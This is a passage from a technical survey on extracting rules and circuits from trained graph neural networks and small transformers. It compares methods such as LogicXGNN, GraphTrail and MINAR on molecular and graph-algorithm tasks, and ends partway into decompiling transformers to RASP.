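*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from a trained network without changing it. In a network with $L$ rounds of message passing, a node's state can depend only on nodes at most $L$ edges away. The method therefore assigns each node in the training graphs a short code for the shape of the neighbourhood within $L$ edges of it, ignoring atom types. Neighbourhoods with the same shape get the same code.

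The next step uses the network's internal states. The network averages the final states $h_v$ of all nodes and classifies the graph from that average. Geng and colleagues fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the average, and keep the positions $k$ and thresholds $T_k$ that the tree uses. They then apply the same thresholds to each node separately:

$$b_k(v) = 1 \ \text{ if } h_v[k] \ge T_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

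A predicate pairs one shape code with one string of these bits. It is true of a graph if at least one node has both. This simplifies what the network does, because an average can exceed a threshold due to one very high value or many slightly high ones, and the bits do not distinguish these cases.

To get rules, the method makes a table with a row for each training graph and a column for each predicate, and fits a second decision tree that predicts the class. The table includes only graphs that the network classified correctly, so the network's mistakes have no influence on the rules. For Mutagenicity, a tree two questions deep gives

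$$(\neg p_2 \wedge p_{20}) \vee (p_2 \wedge \neg p_{38}) \Rightarrow \text{mutagenic}.$$

As code, this is

```python
def mutagenic(molecule):
    if has(molecule, p2):
        return not has(molecule, p38)
    return has(molecule, p20)
```

In the last step, called grounding, Geng and colleagues connect each predicate to something a person can look for in a graph. They collect the neighbourhoods that satisfy a predicate and show the most frequent ones. They fit another decision tree to predict the bits from the atoms and bonds when several predicates share a shape. One BBBP predicate is grounded as two alternative conditions. In the first, a certain position in the shape holds an oxygen atom, and at least one bond in a group of four joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position holds no oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

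A small worked example in the paper has five graphs and a network with one round of messages. The method finds six predicates, but the final rule uses only one, which Geng and colleagues translate as "some node has exactly two neighbours". In both class 1 graphs, the two nodes with two neighbours are also joined to each other as part of a triangle, so "the graph contains a triangle" fits just as well. A chain of three nodes would be in class 1 under the first translation but not the second.

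The larger printed rules contain flaws that readers would probably notice only when implementing them in code. In the rule for IMDB, a dataset of film-actor networks, two of the alternatives for class 1 require the same predicate to be both true and false. For BAMultiShapes, Geng and colleagues report that their rules recover the correct rule, and they match the pair $p_{280} \wedge p_{113}$ to "wheel and grid". But on that branch the printed formula gives class 1 whether or not $p_{113}$ holds. The network classifies only 80.5% of the BAMultiShapes graphs correctly, so the correct rule would disagree with it on about a fifth of them.

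### Earlier surrogates: GLGExplainer and GraphTrail

Azzolin and colleagues introduced GLGExplainer in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022). It starts from explanations of single predictions, produced by another program that marks the part of each graph that mattered most to the network's prediction. It groups these subgraphs into clusters, treats each cluster as a concept, and fits a Boolean formula over the concepts to the network's predictions. Azzolin and colleagues reported formulas that matched the correct explanations perfectly on artificial data.

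Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GraphTrail*, could not reproduce those results. They found that a single cluster often held very different subgraphs. In one cluster, five samples were of four different kinds. They also suspect that the published score on Mutagenicity was too high, because the code that explained individual predictions used only training molecules with a nitro or amine group. That would mean people had supplied some of the concepts. The formula is also hard to use without neural networks, since assigning a new graph to clusters requires running the explanation program and computing an embedding (a list of numbers) for each subgraph.

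GraphTrail uses a graph network's computation trees as concepts. A node's computation tree lists the node, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on for $L$ rounds, and it determines the node's final state. The same node can appear several times, because messages also travel back. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ such trees, far fewer than its possible subgraphs. GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, the average change in the network's performance when a tree is added to a selection of others. An evolutionary search then looks for a short Boolean formula that reproduces the network's answers from the highest-ranked trees. On the Mutagenicity dataset, the formula agreed with the network on 72% of test molecules, compared with 55% when Armgaan and colleagues chose the trees at random.

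The subgraphs shown for this formula also make chemical sense. Chemists have described eight groups of atoms that together identify 75% of the mutagens in the dataset. GraphTrail found four of them, including the aromatic nitro and aromatic amine groups. It also found two partial structures that could be extended to two more of the groups.

### Rules that agree in concept space but not as subgraphs

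Both methods measure agreement using their internal concepts, which are clusters in one case and computation trees in the other, but they give the user a formula with a picture of one subgraph for each concept. If a picture is a poor example of its concept, the formula the user reads differs from the one that was scored. Armgaan and colleagues tested this on GLGExplainer by replacing each cluster with its most typical subgraph and searching for that subgraph in the test graphs. Agreement fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48% to zero on BAMultiShapes.

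Geng and colleagues then applied the same test to GraphTrail. They count a prediction as wrong if no class rule applies or more than one does, and they give both classes equal weight, so a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%. These are their results on test graphs, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN, subgraphs |
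|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
| BBBP | 52.5% | no rules | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% |

The clearest case is BBBP, where GraphTrail's formula over computation trees matched the network almost perfectly, but none of the subgraphs it displayed was a possible piece of a molecule, so the displayed rule could not distinguish the classes. The evidence on Mutagenicity is weaker than Geng and colleagues suggest. They state in their introduction that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs there is chemically valid, but by their own measurements 61.9% are.

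According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail's developers acknowledged that impossible subgraphs can occur, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring, and said they had redrawn the published ones by hand. The cause is a programming error that matches atoms to positions in the wrong order, and a comment in the released code marks the line as incorrect. The developers replied that the error does not affect the agreement scores, which depend only on the trees. This is a fair defence of the formula, since a programmer given the trees could re-implement it without the faulty pictures, although trees with repeated atoms are harder to read than molecules. Azzolin and colleagues told Geng and colleagues that they too had trouble reproducing their own results consistently, because training involves so much randomness.

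The comparison also gives LogicXGNN an advantage. A GraphTrail concept counts as present only if its single example subgraph occurs in the graph, while a LogicXGNN predicate can also count through its more general grounding rule. Geng and colleagues report their best result across several tree depths. They give no score for LogicXGNN before grounding, so it is unclear how much agreement is lost in grounding.

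High agreement can also mean little. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN's rules matched the predictions of two other kinds of network 100% of the time, but those networks were right on only 47.5% of the graphs. They probably gave the same answer for every graph, which is an easy rule to extract.

Armgaan and colleagues point out that different subgraphs can produce identical computation trees, a problem that correct drawings would not solve. For example, if all atoms are carbon, every atom in a ring of three has the same tree as every atom in a ring of six, because each atom has two carbon neighbours, which each have two carbon neighbours, and so on. A formula that mentions one ring therefore describes the network's behaviour no better than a formula that mentions the other. Subgraphs are easier to understand than computation trees, but they can include distinctions that the network cannot make.

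### Networks with the logic built in

Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025), in *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, avoid a separate surrogate by making every layer of the network readable as a rule. In their network, LogiX-GIN, each node holds a list of bits. A layer counts how many neighbours have each bit, converts the counts back to bits by checking whether they fall in learned ranges, and combines these bits using weights that cannot be negative. Ragno (2025), in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives an example of the last step:

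$$y = \sigma(5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.5).$$

The output counts as true when the weighted sum exceeds 2.5. The input $x_1$ is enough alone, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ are enough only together, so the rule is $x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3)$. Towell and Shavlik read rules from weights similarly, but they had to assume that units were fully on or off. LogiX-GIN's training pushes its units towards those values. Because such a network is hard to train directly, Ragno and colleagues first train an ordinary network, then make each logic layer imitate the corresponding ordinary layer, and finally train the logic network on the real task.

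Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues (2026), in *LogiX-Me*, print a typical rule that LogiX-GIN learned on MUTAG, a small dataset of nitroaromatic compounds:

$$\exists_{>0}\, y\,\Big(E(x,y) \wedge C(y) \wedge \exists_{>0}\, z\,\big(E(y,z) \wedge N(z) \wedge \exists_{>1}\, w\,(E(z,w) \wedge O(w))\big)\Big).$$

$E$ means that two atoms share a bond, and $\exists_{>1}$ means "there is more than one". Atom $x$ satisfies the rule if it is bonded to a carbon, which is bonded to a nitrogen, which is bonded to at least two oxygens. A chemist would recognise a nitro group attached to carbon and could search a database for compounds with this arrangement to see how many are mutagenic. The rule doesn't require the carbon to be part of an aromatic ring, as the known warning sign for mutagenicity does, and it doesn't distinguish single from double bonds. Most compounds in this dataset should satisfy it whatever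 their label, so it can be only one part of the classification.

Palumbo and colleagues add bond types in their network, LogiX-Me. Their example rule requires a single bond from carbon to nitrogen and a double bond from nitrogen to oxygen. It doesn't require a second oxygen, so it also covers nitroso groups, which have only one. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.3% on MUTAG, but fell by less than one point on Mutagenicity and NCI1.

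The count ranges in a LogiX-GIN rule repeat because the function that defines them is periodic. A unit that is on for two to four neighbours is on again for six to eight, and anyone re-implementing the rule would need to know this. The repetition rarely matters for molecules, where atoms have few bonds, but it could matter in a social network.

*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* puts the readable part at the end of the network instead. The method collects small tree-shaped neighbourhoods from the training graphs and keeps as concepts those that give the most information about the class. The network scores each concept and predicts the class from a weighted sum of the scores. On DHFR, a dataset of molecules tested against an enzyme, two of the most heavily weighted concepts were the purine and pteridine rings, which biochemists know to be important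 in drugs that block this enzyme. The best version classified 86.1% of these molecules correctly, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary network and 77.2% for GraphTrail.

Those figures don't show that the selected concepts matter. When the researchers replaced them with randomly chosen ones, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on DHFR and at most 1.1 on three other datasets. The scores may carry information beyond their concepts, as in the leakage experiments on images. The researchers also changed the weights of the two ring concepts. Changing one pair of weights corrected 11 errors, changing the other corrected 8, and changing both corrected 15. They take this as evidence that the concepts work in combination, but 15 is less than 11 plus 8, and a weighted sum just adds each concept's contribution.

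Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, remove the network altogether. Their program, SymGraph, builds predicates from neighbourhood shapes and atom types much as LogicXGNN does, but fits its decision trees to the true labels. The following accuracies come from two sets of experiments, the first three rows from *LogicXGNN* and the last three from *Beyond Message Passing*, so only comparisons within each set are reliable:

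| Model or rules | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that LogicXGNN explains | 78.7% | 70.6% | 80.9% |
| LogicXGNN's rules | 68.7% | 63.6% | 78.1% |
| GraphTrail's rules, as subgraphs | 59.7% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary graph network (GIN) | 83.0% | 81.2% | 87.7% |
| LogiX-GIN | 79.0% | 77.6% | 85.1% |
| SymGraph, single decision tree | 81.4% | 76.8% | 87.1% |

LogiX-GIN, which has the logic built in, loses between two and four percentage points, while the rules LogicXGNN extracts after training lose as many as ten. SymGraph's single tree comes close to the ordinary network on two of the three datasets, which suggests that much of what is predictable about these molecules fits into readable rules. But this result does not show how a trained network reaches its answers. Built-in explanations may also be unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) shows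 that the explanations from some popular self-explainable networks do not meet widely accepted definitions of faithfulness.

### The difference between a classification rule and an algorithm

Even a perfectly faithful rule of this kind would be much simpler than breadth-first search. The Mutagenicity code above tests at most two conditions and returns an answer. It keeps no changing state, repeats no step and needs no stopping condition. The function `has` checks the atoms one by one, but the result for one atom doesn't affect how it checks the next.

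Georgiev and colleagues extracted an equally short formula for breadth-first search, "has a visited neighbour". It becomes an algorithm because a loop applies it repeatedly, each step starts from the marks left by the previous one, and a separate rule stops the loop. This lets information travel any distance through the graph.

A classification rule can only use neighbourhoods of a fixed size. Suppose one graph is a ring of 16 identical nodes and another is two separate rings of 8. With three rounds of messages, the number used in GraphTrail's experiments, each node's neighbourhood is a chain of seven nodes in both graphs. Both graphs contain 16 such neighbourhoods, so no formula over them, even one that counts them, can determine whether the graph is connected. Breadth-first search can, because it marks all 16 nodes in the single ring but only 8 in the pair of rings.

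## Shortest paths and reachability read from the weights

Georgiev and colleagues left out shortest-path algorithms, but other researchers have since read one directly from a network's weights without first choosing a list of concepts.

### A graph network that can run Bellman–Ford exactly

The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts by giving the source node distance 0 and every other node a number larger than the sum of all edge lengths, which stands for "not reached yet". Each step replaces every node's distance $d_v$ with $\min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv})$, where $w_{uv}$ is the length of an edge and $N(v)$ contains $v$ and its neighbours, with $w_{vv} = 0$. After $k$ steps, $d_v$ is the length of the shortest path from the source to $v$ that uses at most $k$ edges.

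Suppose the edges are S–A (length 5), S–B (length 1) and B–A (length 2), and S is the source. The first step gives A the distance 5 and B the distance 1. The second step gives A the smallest of 5 + 0, 0 + 5 and 1 + 2, so its distance drops to 3.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, study a graph network that takes the minimum of its messages:

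$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, w_{uv}\big),\ h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big).$$

Here $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small ordinary networks, and each layer $\ell$ has its own pair. If $f_{\text{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ returns the minimum unchanged, one layer performs exactly one Bellman–Ford step.

### Why sparse training forces this solution

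The smallest version of this network has only five parameters:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(q \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(a\,x_u + c\,w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $x_u$ is the current distance of node $u$. The network performs a Bellman–Ford step if $qa = qc = 1$ and $q b_1 + b_2 = 0$. Many settings satisfy these conditions, such as $a = c = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and no biases. Nerem and colleagues prove that eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to enforce them. If the error on every node of those paths is below $\epsilon/20$, the output on any other graph is correct to within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ and an additive error of $\epsilon$.

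A larger network could fit a few small graphs in many other ways. To exclude these, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty $\eta$ for every parameter that is not zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero parameters}).$$

They then count how many parameters the task needs. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, each small network inside it has $m$ layers of weights, and the task is to run $K$ Bellman–Ford steps. Each $f_{\text{up}}$ needs at least one weight in each of its layers to pass anything on, which makes $mL$ in total. In $K$ of the network's layers, $f_{\text{agg}}$ needs one weight in each of its own layers and an extra one at its input, because it has to read both a distance and an edge length. This adds $mK + K$. For $K = L = m = 2$, the total is $4 + 4 + 2 = 10$.

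The training set includes graphs on which no network with fewer parameters can be accurate, and each additional parameter costs $\eta$. A network close to the lowest possible loss therefore has exactly this many. Each small network inside it is then just a chain of single weights, and the whole layer reduces to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k w_{uv}\big).$$

The other training graphs are paths with various edge lengths, and they restrict the numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ to values that give correct distances. For two steps, the training set contains only 13 graphs. If $\eta$ is small enough and the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, every output on a graph of any size is correct to within a factor of $1 \pm M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

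The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. Gradient-based training cannot use this penalty directly, because a count changes in jumps. Nerem and colleagues used the L1 penalty instead, and the trained network met the theorem's conditions. Its test loss was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. When they ran the two-step network three times in a row to get six steps on graphs of 1,000 nodes, the loss was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

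People supplied much of this solution by choosing the minimum operation, setting the number of layers and taking the training answers from Bellman–Ford itself. But the network is still a good test for a tool that extracts circuits, because the theory predicts what the weights should look like.

### Finding ten connections among 18,240

He, Jenne and colleagues built such a tool in *MINAR* (2026) and first tried it on a two-layer network of this kind with 18,240 connections between individual units.

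Ablating the connections one at a time would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching, a method from research on language models, estimates all the effects together. It compares a normal input with a corrupted one on the same graph. He and colleagues corrupted their inputs by setting every edge length to zero and swapping the starting values, so that the source had 1,000 and all other nodes had 0. The score of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is

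$$\text{score}_{ij} = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the values of unit $i$ on the normal and corrupted inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The derivative measures how sensitive $\mathcal{L}$ is to unit $j$. Scoring all connections takes two runs of the network and one calculation of derivatives. A slower variant averages the derivative over several inputs between the corrupted and normal ones.

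A graph network runs every unit once per node, so each connection gets as many scores as the graph has nodes. He et al. average these scores over the nodes, then over the graphs, and take the absolute value last, so a connection with opposite effects at different nodes can get a score near zero.

To build the circuit, the tool takes the highest-scoring connection and finds the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score. It adds the whole path, then repeats this with the highest-scoring connection not yet included. Because the circuit consists of complete paths, it can run as a network by itself.

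The tool found a circuit of ten connections, the number that the theory predicts. He and colleagues tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. For each graph, the test loss adds up the relative errors of all nodes within two steps of the source:

| Version of the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| All 18,240 connections | 0.0578 |
| Only the ten in the circuit | 0.0545 |
| All except those ten | 21,870.68 |

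The last figure is so large partly because the loss divides by the predicted distance, which makes it enormous when predictions are near zero. The figure still shows that the rest of the network cannot compute distances. Four more training runs produced circuits that work the same way but use different units.

Attribution patching was not essential here. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights gave the same ten, probably because the L1 penalty had already pushed most of the others close to zero.

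The circuit is simple enough to rewrite as code:

```python
def two_steps(dist, neighbours, length):
    # neighbours[v] includes v itself, and length[v, v] is 0
    for step in range(2):
        dist = {v: min(dist[u] + length[u, v] for u in neighbours[v])
                for v in dist}
    return dist
```

This code is exact, while the network's distances are slightly off because its weights only approximate the ideal values. The complete algorithm also needs a loop that continues until no distance changes, but the circuit always performs two steps.

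After 1,000 passes through the training data, the network already did well on the large test graphs, but the smallest circuit the researchers found that could replace it had 73 connections. The circuit had 31 connections after 2,000 passes and ten by 3,000. He and colleagues found that the additional connections were necessary to the computation earlier in training. Stopping training as soon as the test results were good would have left a circuit that was much harder to read.

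In an earlier version of the experiment, the graphs had no edges from a node to itself, so the minimum over messages left out the node's own distance. The network learned to make this comparison inside $f_{\text{up}}$, with a circuit of 17 connections that uses the identity

$$\min(a, b) = a - \max(0,\ a - b).$$

Here $a$ is the best distance through a neighbour and $b$ is the node's own distance. The learned weights are slightly unequal, so the unit that computes the correction switches on only when $0.5905a > 0.6102b$, or when $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than about 3.3%. If a node's own distance is 10 and the best distance through a neighbour is 10.2, the correction stays at zero and the network carries 10.2 forward instead of 10. Describing the network as taking the minimum would omit this error.

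### Reachability computed from distance

He and colleagues then trained a network on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search together. Each node had a second input, 1 for the source and 0 for all others, and the network had to predict both the node's distance and whether the search reaches it within two steps. They added trees to the test set so that more nodes would be out of reach. The network predicted reachability correctly for 100% of the test nodes, in graphs far larger than the training graphs.

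Its circuit has 11 of 18,432 connections and is almost identical to the one for distances alone. The network does not spread marks from node to node, as breadth-first search does. It takes a unit $h$ that represents the distance it has just computed, and calculates

$$r = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463.$$

A positive $r$ means "reachable". This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answers by a rule other than the intended one. The same shortcut appeared in four more training runs.

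The expression changes sign at $h = 2.6463 / 0.2927 \approx 9.04$:

| $h$ | $r$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | reachable |
| 3 | 1.77 | reachable |
| 9.04 | 0 | boundary |
| 30 | −6.13 | not reachable |
| 1,000 | −290.05 | not reachable |

Under this rule, a node is therefore reachable if its distance is small. The rule works because nodes that the search has not reached still have a distance of about 1,000, so almost any boundary between the short distances and 1,000 would separate them from the reached nodes. The unit $h$ may hold a multiple of the distance, so a value of 9.04 need not mean a path of length 9.04. If the scale is the same, though, the boundary lies just above 9, the longest distance in the main training paths (4 + 5). Training would then have moved the boundary only about as far as those examples required.

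The formula predicts errors that the test set did not reveal. Suppose a node has $h = 3$ and we multiply every edge length in the graph by ten, for example by switching the units from centimetres to millimetres. Breadth-first search ignores lengths, so its answer stays the same. But $h$ rises to about 30, $r$ falls from 1.77 to −6.13, and the prediction changes to "not reachable". More test graphs with the same range of edge lengths would not expose this error.

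The formula does not fully describe the network. The circuit alone gets 98.31% of the reachability answers right, so it disagrees with the full network on about 1.7% of the nodes. Some connections outside the circuit must affect those answers, and the prediction about longer edges still needs to be tested on the full network. The baseline is also high, since accuracy with the circuit removed is 81.98%, the score a network would get by calling every node reachable.

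### Circuits in a network that has not learned the algorithm

He and colleagues also studied a network that often gives wrong answers. They trained one shared graph network on seven tasks, using graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. The tasks included depth-first search, which follows one path until it finds no new node, then goes back to the last node with an unexplored neighbour. They also included Prim's algorithm, which builds a minimum spanning tree from a start node by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that leads to a new node.

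| Task | What the network predicts | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | each node's predecessor | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | each node's predecessor | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | each node's predecessor | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim | each node's predecessor | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Bellman–Ford | each node's predecessor | 93.75% | 82.55% |
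| Articulation points | nodes whose removal disconnects the graph | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | edges whose removal disconnects the graph | 78.68% | 88.22% |

The low scores are typical for this kind of network. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested a similar one on graphs of 80 nodes, and it got 51.6% of nodes right for Prim's algorithm and 30.4% for depth-first search, but no whole graph right. Their discrete network, trained on intermediate steps, made no errors on either task. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a network on final answers alone, and it performed depth-first search perfectly on test graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. That network stores information about every pair of nodes and passes on only the results of comparisons.

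The tool found a circuit for each task in the shared network, which has 99,712 connections. He and colleagues measured how many of the full network's answers stay the same when only the circuit runs, and how many change when the circuit is removed. Neither measure uses the correct answer, so a circuit can score well on a task that the network mostly fails. They searched for the circuits on graphs of 16 nodes, so it is unknown whether the same connections cause the errors at 80 nodes.

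For such a task, a circuit shows where in the network the answers come from, but not what procedure produces them. The name "the Prim circuit" only identifies the task that the network was trained on. He and colleagues could turn the ten Bellman–Ford connections into a formula, but they offer no formula or program for these seven circuits, which are much larger. A procedure that explains this network would have to make the same mistakes as the network.

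The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman–Ford share many connections, as do those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. He and colleagues suggest that this sharing could explain why training on related tasks together helps. It might also cause errors. For example, suppose a graph has edges S–A (length 2), A–B (length 2) and S–B (length 3), and both Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms start at S. Dijkstra's algorithm reaches B directly from S, because 3 is less than 2 + 2. Prim's algorithm reaches B from A, because it compares only single edges, and 2 is less than 3. A network that used path lengths for both tasks would wrongly connect B to S when running Prim's algorithm. The overlap is consistent with this mistake, but it could also mean only that both tasks use the same units to read edge lengths.

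One could also check whether the network's internal states follow the steps of the textbook algorithm. *FloydNet* (2026) reports such a match for a different network, on the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but notes that the match alone does not show that the network faithfully executes the algorithm.

### Relational circuits with proofs

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) use proofs instead of tests on sample graphs. They train small networks on family trees and directed graphs with 10 to 40 objects. Each network updates true-or-false values for objects or pairs of objects, and training also selects which connections to keep. A finished network can become a component of the next one.

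To extract a formula, their program divides all possible inputs into a finite number of cases and, for each case, calculates an interval that must contain the network's output. For the concept "has a father", the output is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. An output of zero or more means "true", so the formula is $\exists y\ \text{father}(x,y)$. The number of cases stays finite for graphs of any size because the network combines information only through maxima and through sums capped at 8.

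A second program compares the formula with the correct one. For most of the formulas it can handle, any difference between the two also appears on a small graph containing only the objects needed to make one of them true, so the program can prove that they agree on every finite graph in the declared domain by checking all such small graphs. The domain here is directed graphs with coloured nodes and no edges from a node to itself.

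One network learned whether a path of at most six edges leads from $x$ to $y$. Its formula simplifies to

$$\text{reach}_4(x,y) \vee \exists z\,\big(\text{reach}_2(x,z) \wedge \text{reach}_4(z,y)\big),$$

where $\text{reach}_k$ means "reachable within $k$ edges". The target formula combines the two parts in the opposite order. Both are correct, because a path of six edges can be split after the second edge or after the fourth. As code, the learned rule is

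```python
def reach6(x, y, nodes):
    return x != y and (reach4(x, y) or
                       any(reach2(x, z) and reach4(z, y) for z in nodes))
```

Only two of ten training runs produced a network that passed the proof for six edges, although accuracy averaged 97.56%. For four edges, all ten passed. The proofs also catch rules that fit the test data by accident. Two networks that had to recognise nodes with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges made no errors on the validation and test graphs. But their formulas also required at least one node in the graph that was not red, so they fail when every node is red.

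This method still depends on people knowing the answer, because the checking program uses the correct formula to accept or reject each network. Hara and Watanabe also decided that the six-edge network should build on the two-edge and four-edge ones. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, with no rounding errors, and the learned rule is limited to six edges.

Mohsenvand proves that a small trained network can correctly decide whether one person is an ancestor of another through chains of any length. The network learned from yes-or-no answers, using family statements that a language model had read. It trained on at most 16 statements at a time and answered every question correctly with 1,000. Each trained layer amounts to a finite table, so two finite checks on the weights can settle whether it is correct at every size. All 23 layers that had learned the task passed. The guarantee assumes that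 the family relations contain no cycles and that the language model has read the statements correctly.

Similar proofs exist for arithmetic. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained networks to do written arithmetic by showing them what an expert program reads and writes and where it moves, but not its internal states. They extracted small finite-state machines from these networks and proved that the machines correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. The training examples for addition had at most three digits.

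### Which graph algorithms networks can learn exactly

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study when training is guaranteed to produce the right algorithm, which would make extracting it afterwards unnecessary. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend the result of Nerem and colleagues. For $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford, they need only $K + 1$ training paths, and they replace the count of non-zero parameters with a weighted L1 penalty that gradient-based training can use. However, both the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with $K$.

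They also prove that standard message passing cannot accurately compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, even with one node marked as a starting point, because it cannot tell certain graphs apart. This result does not directly explain the 48% for Prim's algorithm, since the nodes in that experiment also had position numbers.

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) train networks on the individual instructions that a node carries out, written in binary. They prove that a graph network built from these trained parts runs breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, averaging over many of them, and a limit on the number of neighbours per node. The required number of networks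 can reach the thousands even in small cases, so they ran experiments only on the simplest task, passing a message through a graph. Because the training data already lists the algorithm's instructions, the result offers no way to discover an unknown algorithm.

Wittig and colleagues do not guarantee that gradient-based training will reach the low loss their theorems require. Their analysis also covers only algorithms that run in polynomial time, and they leave approximate methods for hard combinatorial problems to future work.

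## Small transformers translated into programs

The networks in the previous sections work on graphs. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens, such as letters or numbers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position and updates these lists in each layer. Attention heads first copy information between positions, and then a small ordinary network, the MLP, changes each position's list separately. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into programs, some only a few lines long.

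### Select, aggregate and apply a function

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the programming language RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. `select` marks, for each position, which positions it should read from, and `aggregate` averages the values found there. Together they act like an attention head. Element-wise operations apply a function at each position separately, like an MLP. This program reverses a string:

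```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "abc", position 0 reads from position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, position 1 reads from itself, and position 2 reads from position 0, which gives "cba". If a position reads from two others that hold the numbers 10 and 20, it receives their average, 15. RASP has no loop that goes through the sequence token by token, because a transformer processes all positions in parallel.

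Zhou, Bradley and colleagues defined a restricted version of the language in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones (length generalisation) if a short program in the restricted language solves the task. The conjecture concerns which programs exist for a task, so it could be true even if no trained network runs such a program.

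Lindner, Kramár and colleagues' compiler, described in *Tracr* (2023), turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Because researchers already know the algorithm in each compiled network, these networks are still useful for testing tools that search for circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues used transformers trained to keep the circuit of a compiled program while having more natural weights. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

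Decompiling means recovering a program from a network's weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs, compiled them into transformer weights, and trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. But compiled weights have a regular structure that ordinary training does not produce. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen instead modified the transformer so that they could automatically convert it into Python after training. These networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size, and ordinary debugging tools worked on the resulting code. Neither approach applies to a standard transformer trained in the usual way, the kind Huang and colleagues decompile.

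### An exact translation with 16 million lines

Their method first rewrites the whole network in a new dialect, D-RASP. A D-RASP program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as attention does. `project` turns a variable into a score for each possible output token.

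In a transformer, each position's list starts as the sum of a part for the token and a part for the position, $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$. An attention head multiplies two such sums to determine how much position $i$ reads from position $s$. Multiplying out the brackets gives four separate terms:

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_s + P p_s) = t_i^\top A_1 t_s + t_i^\top A_2\, p_s + p_i^\top A_3\, t_s + p_i^\top A_4\, p_s .$$

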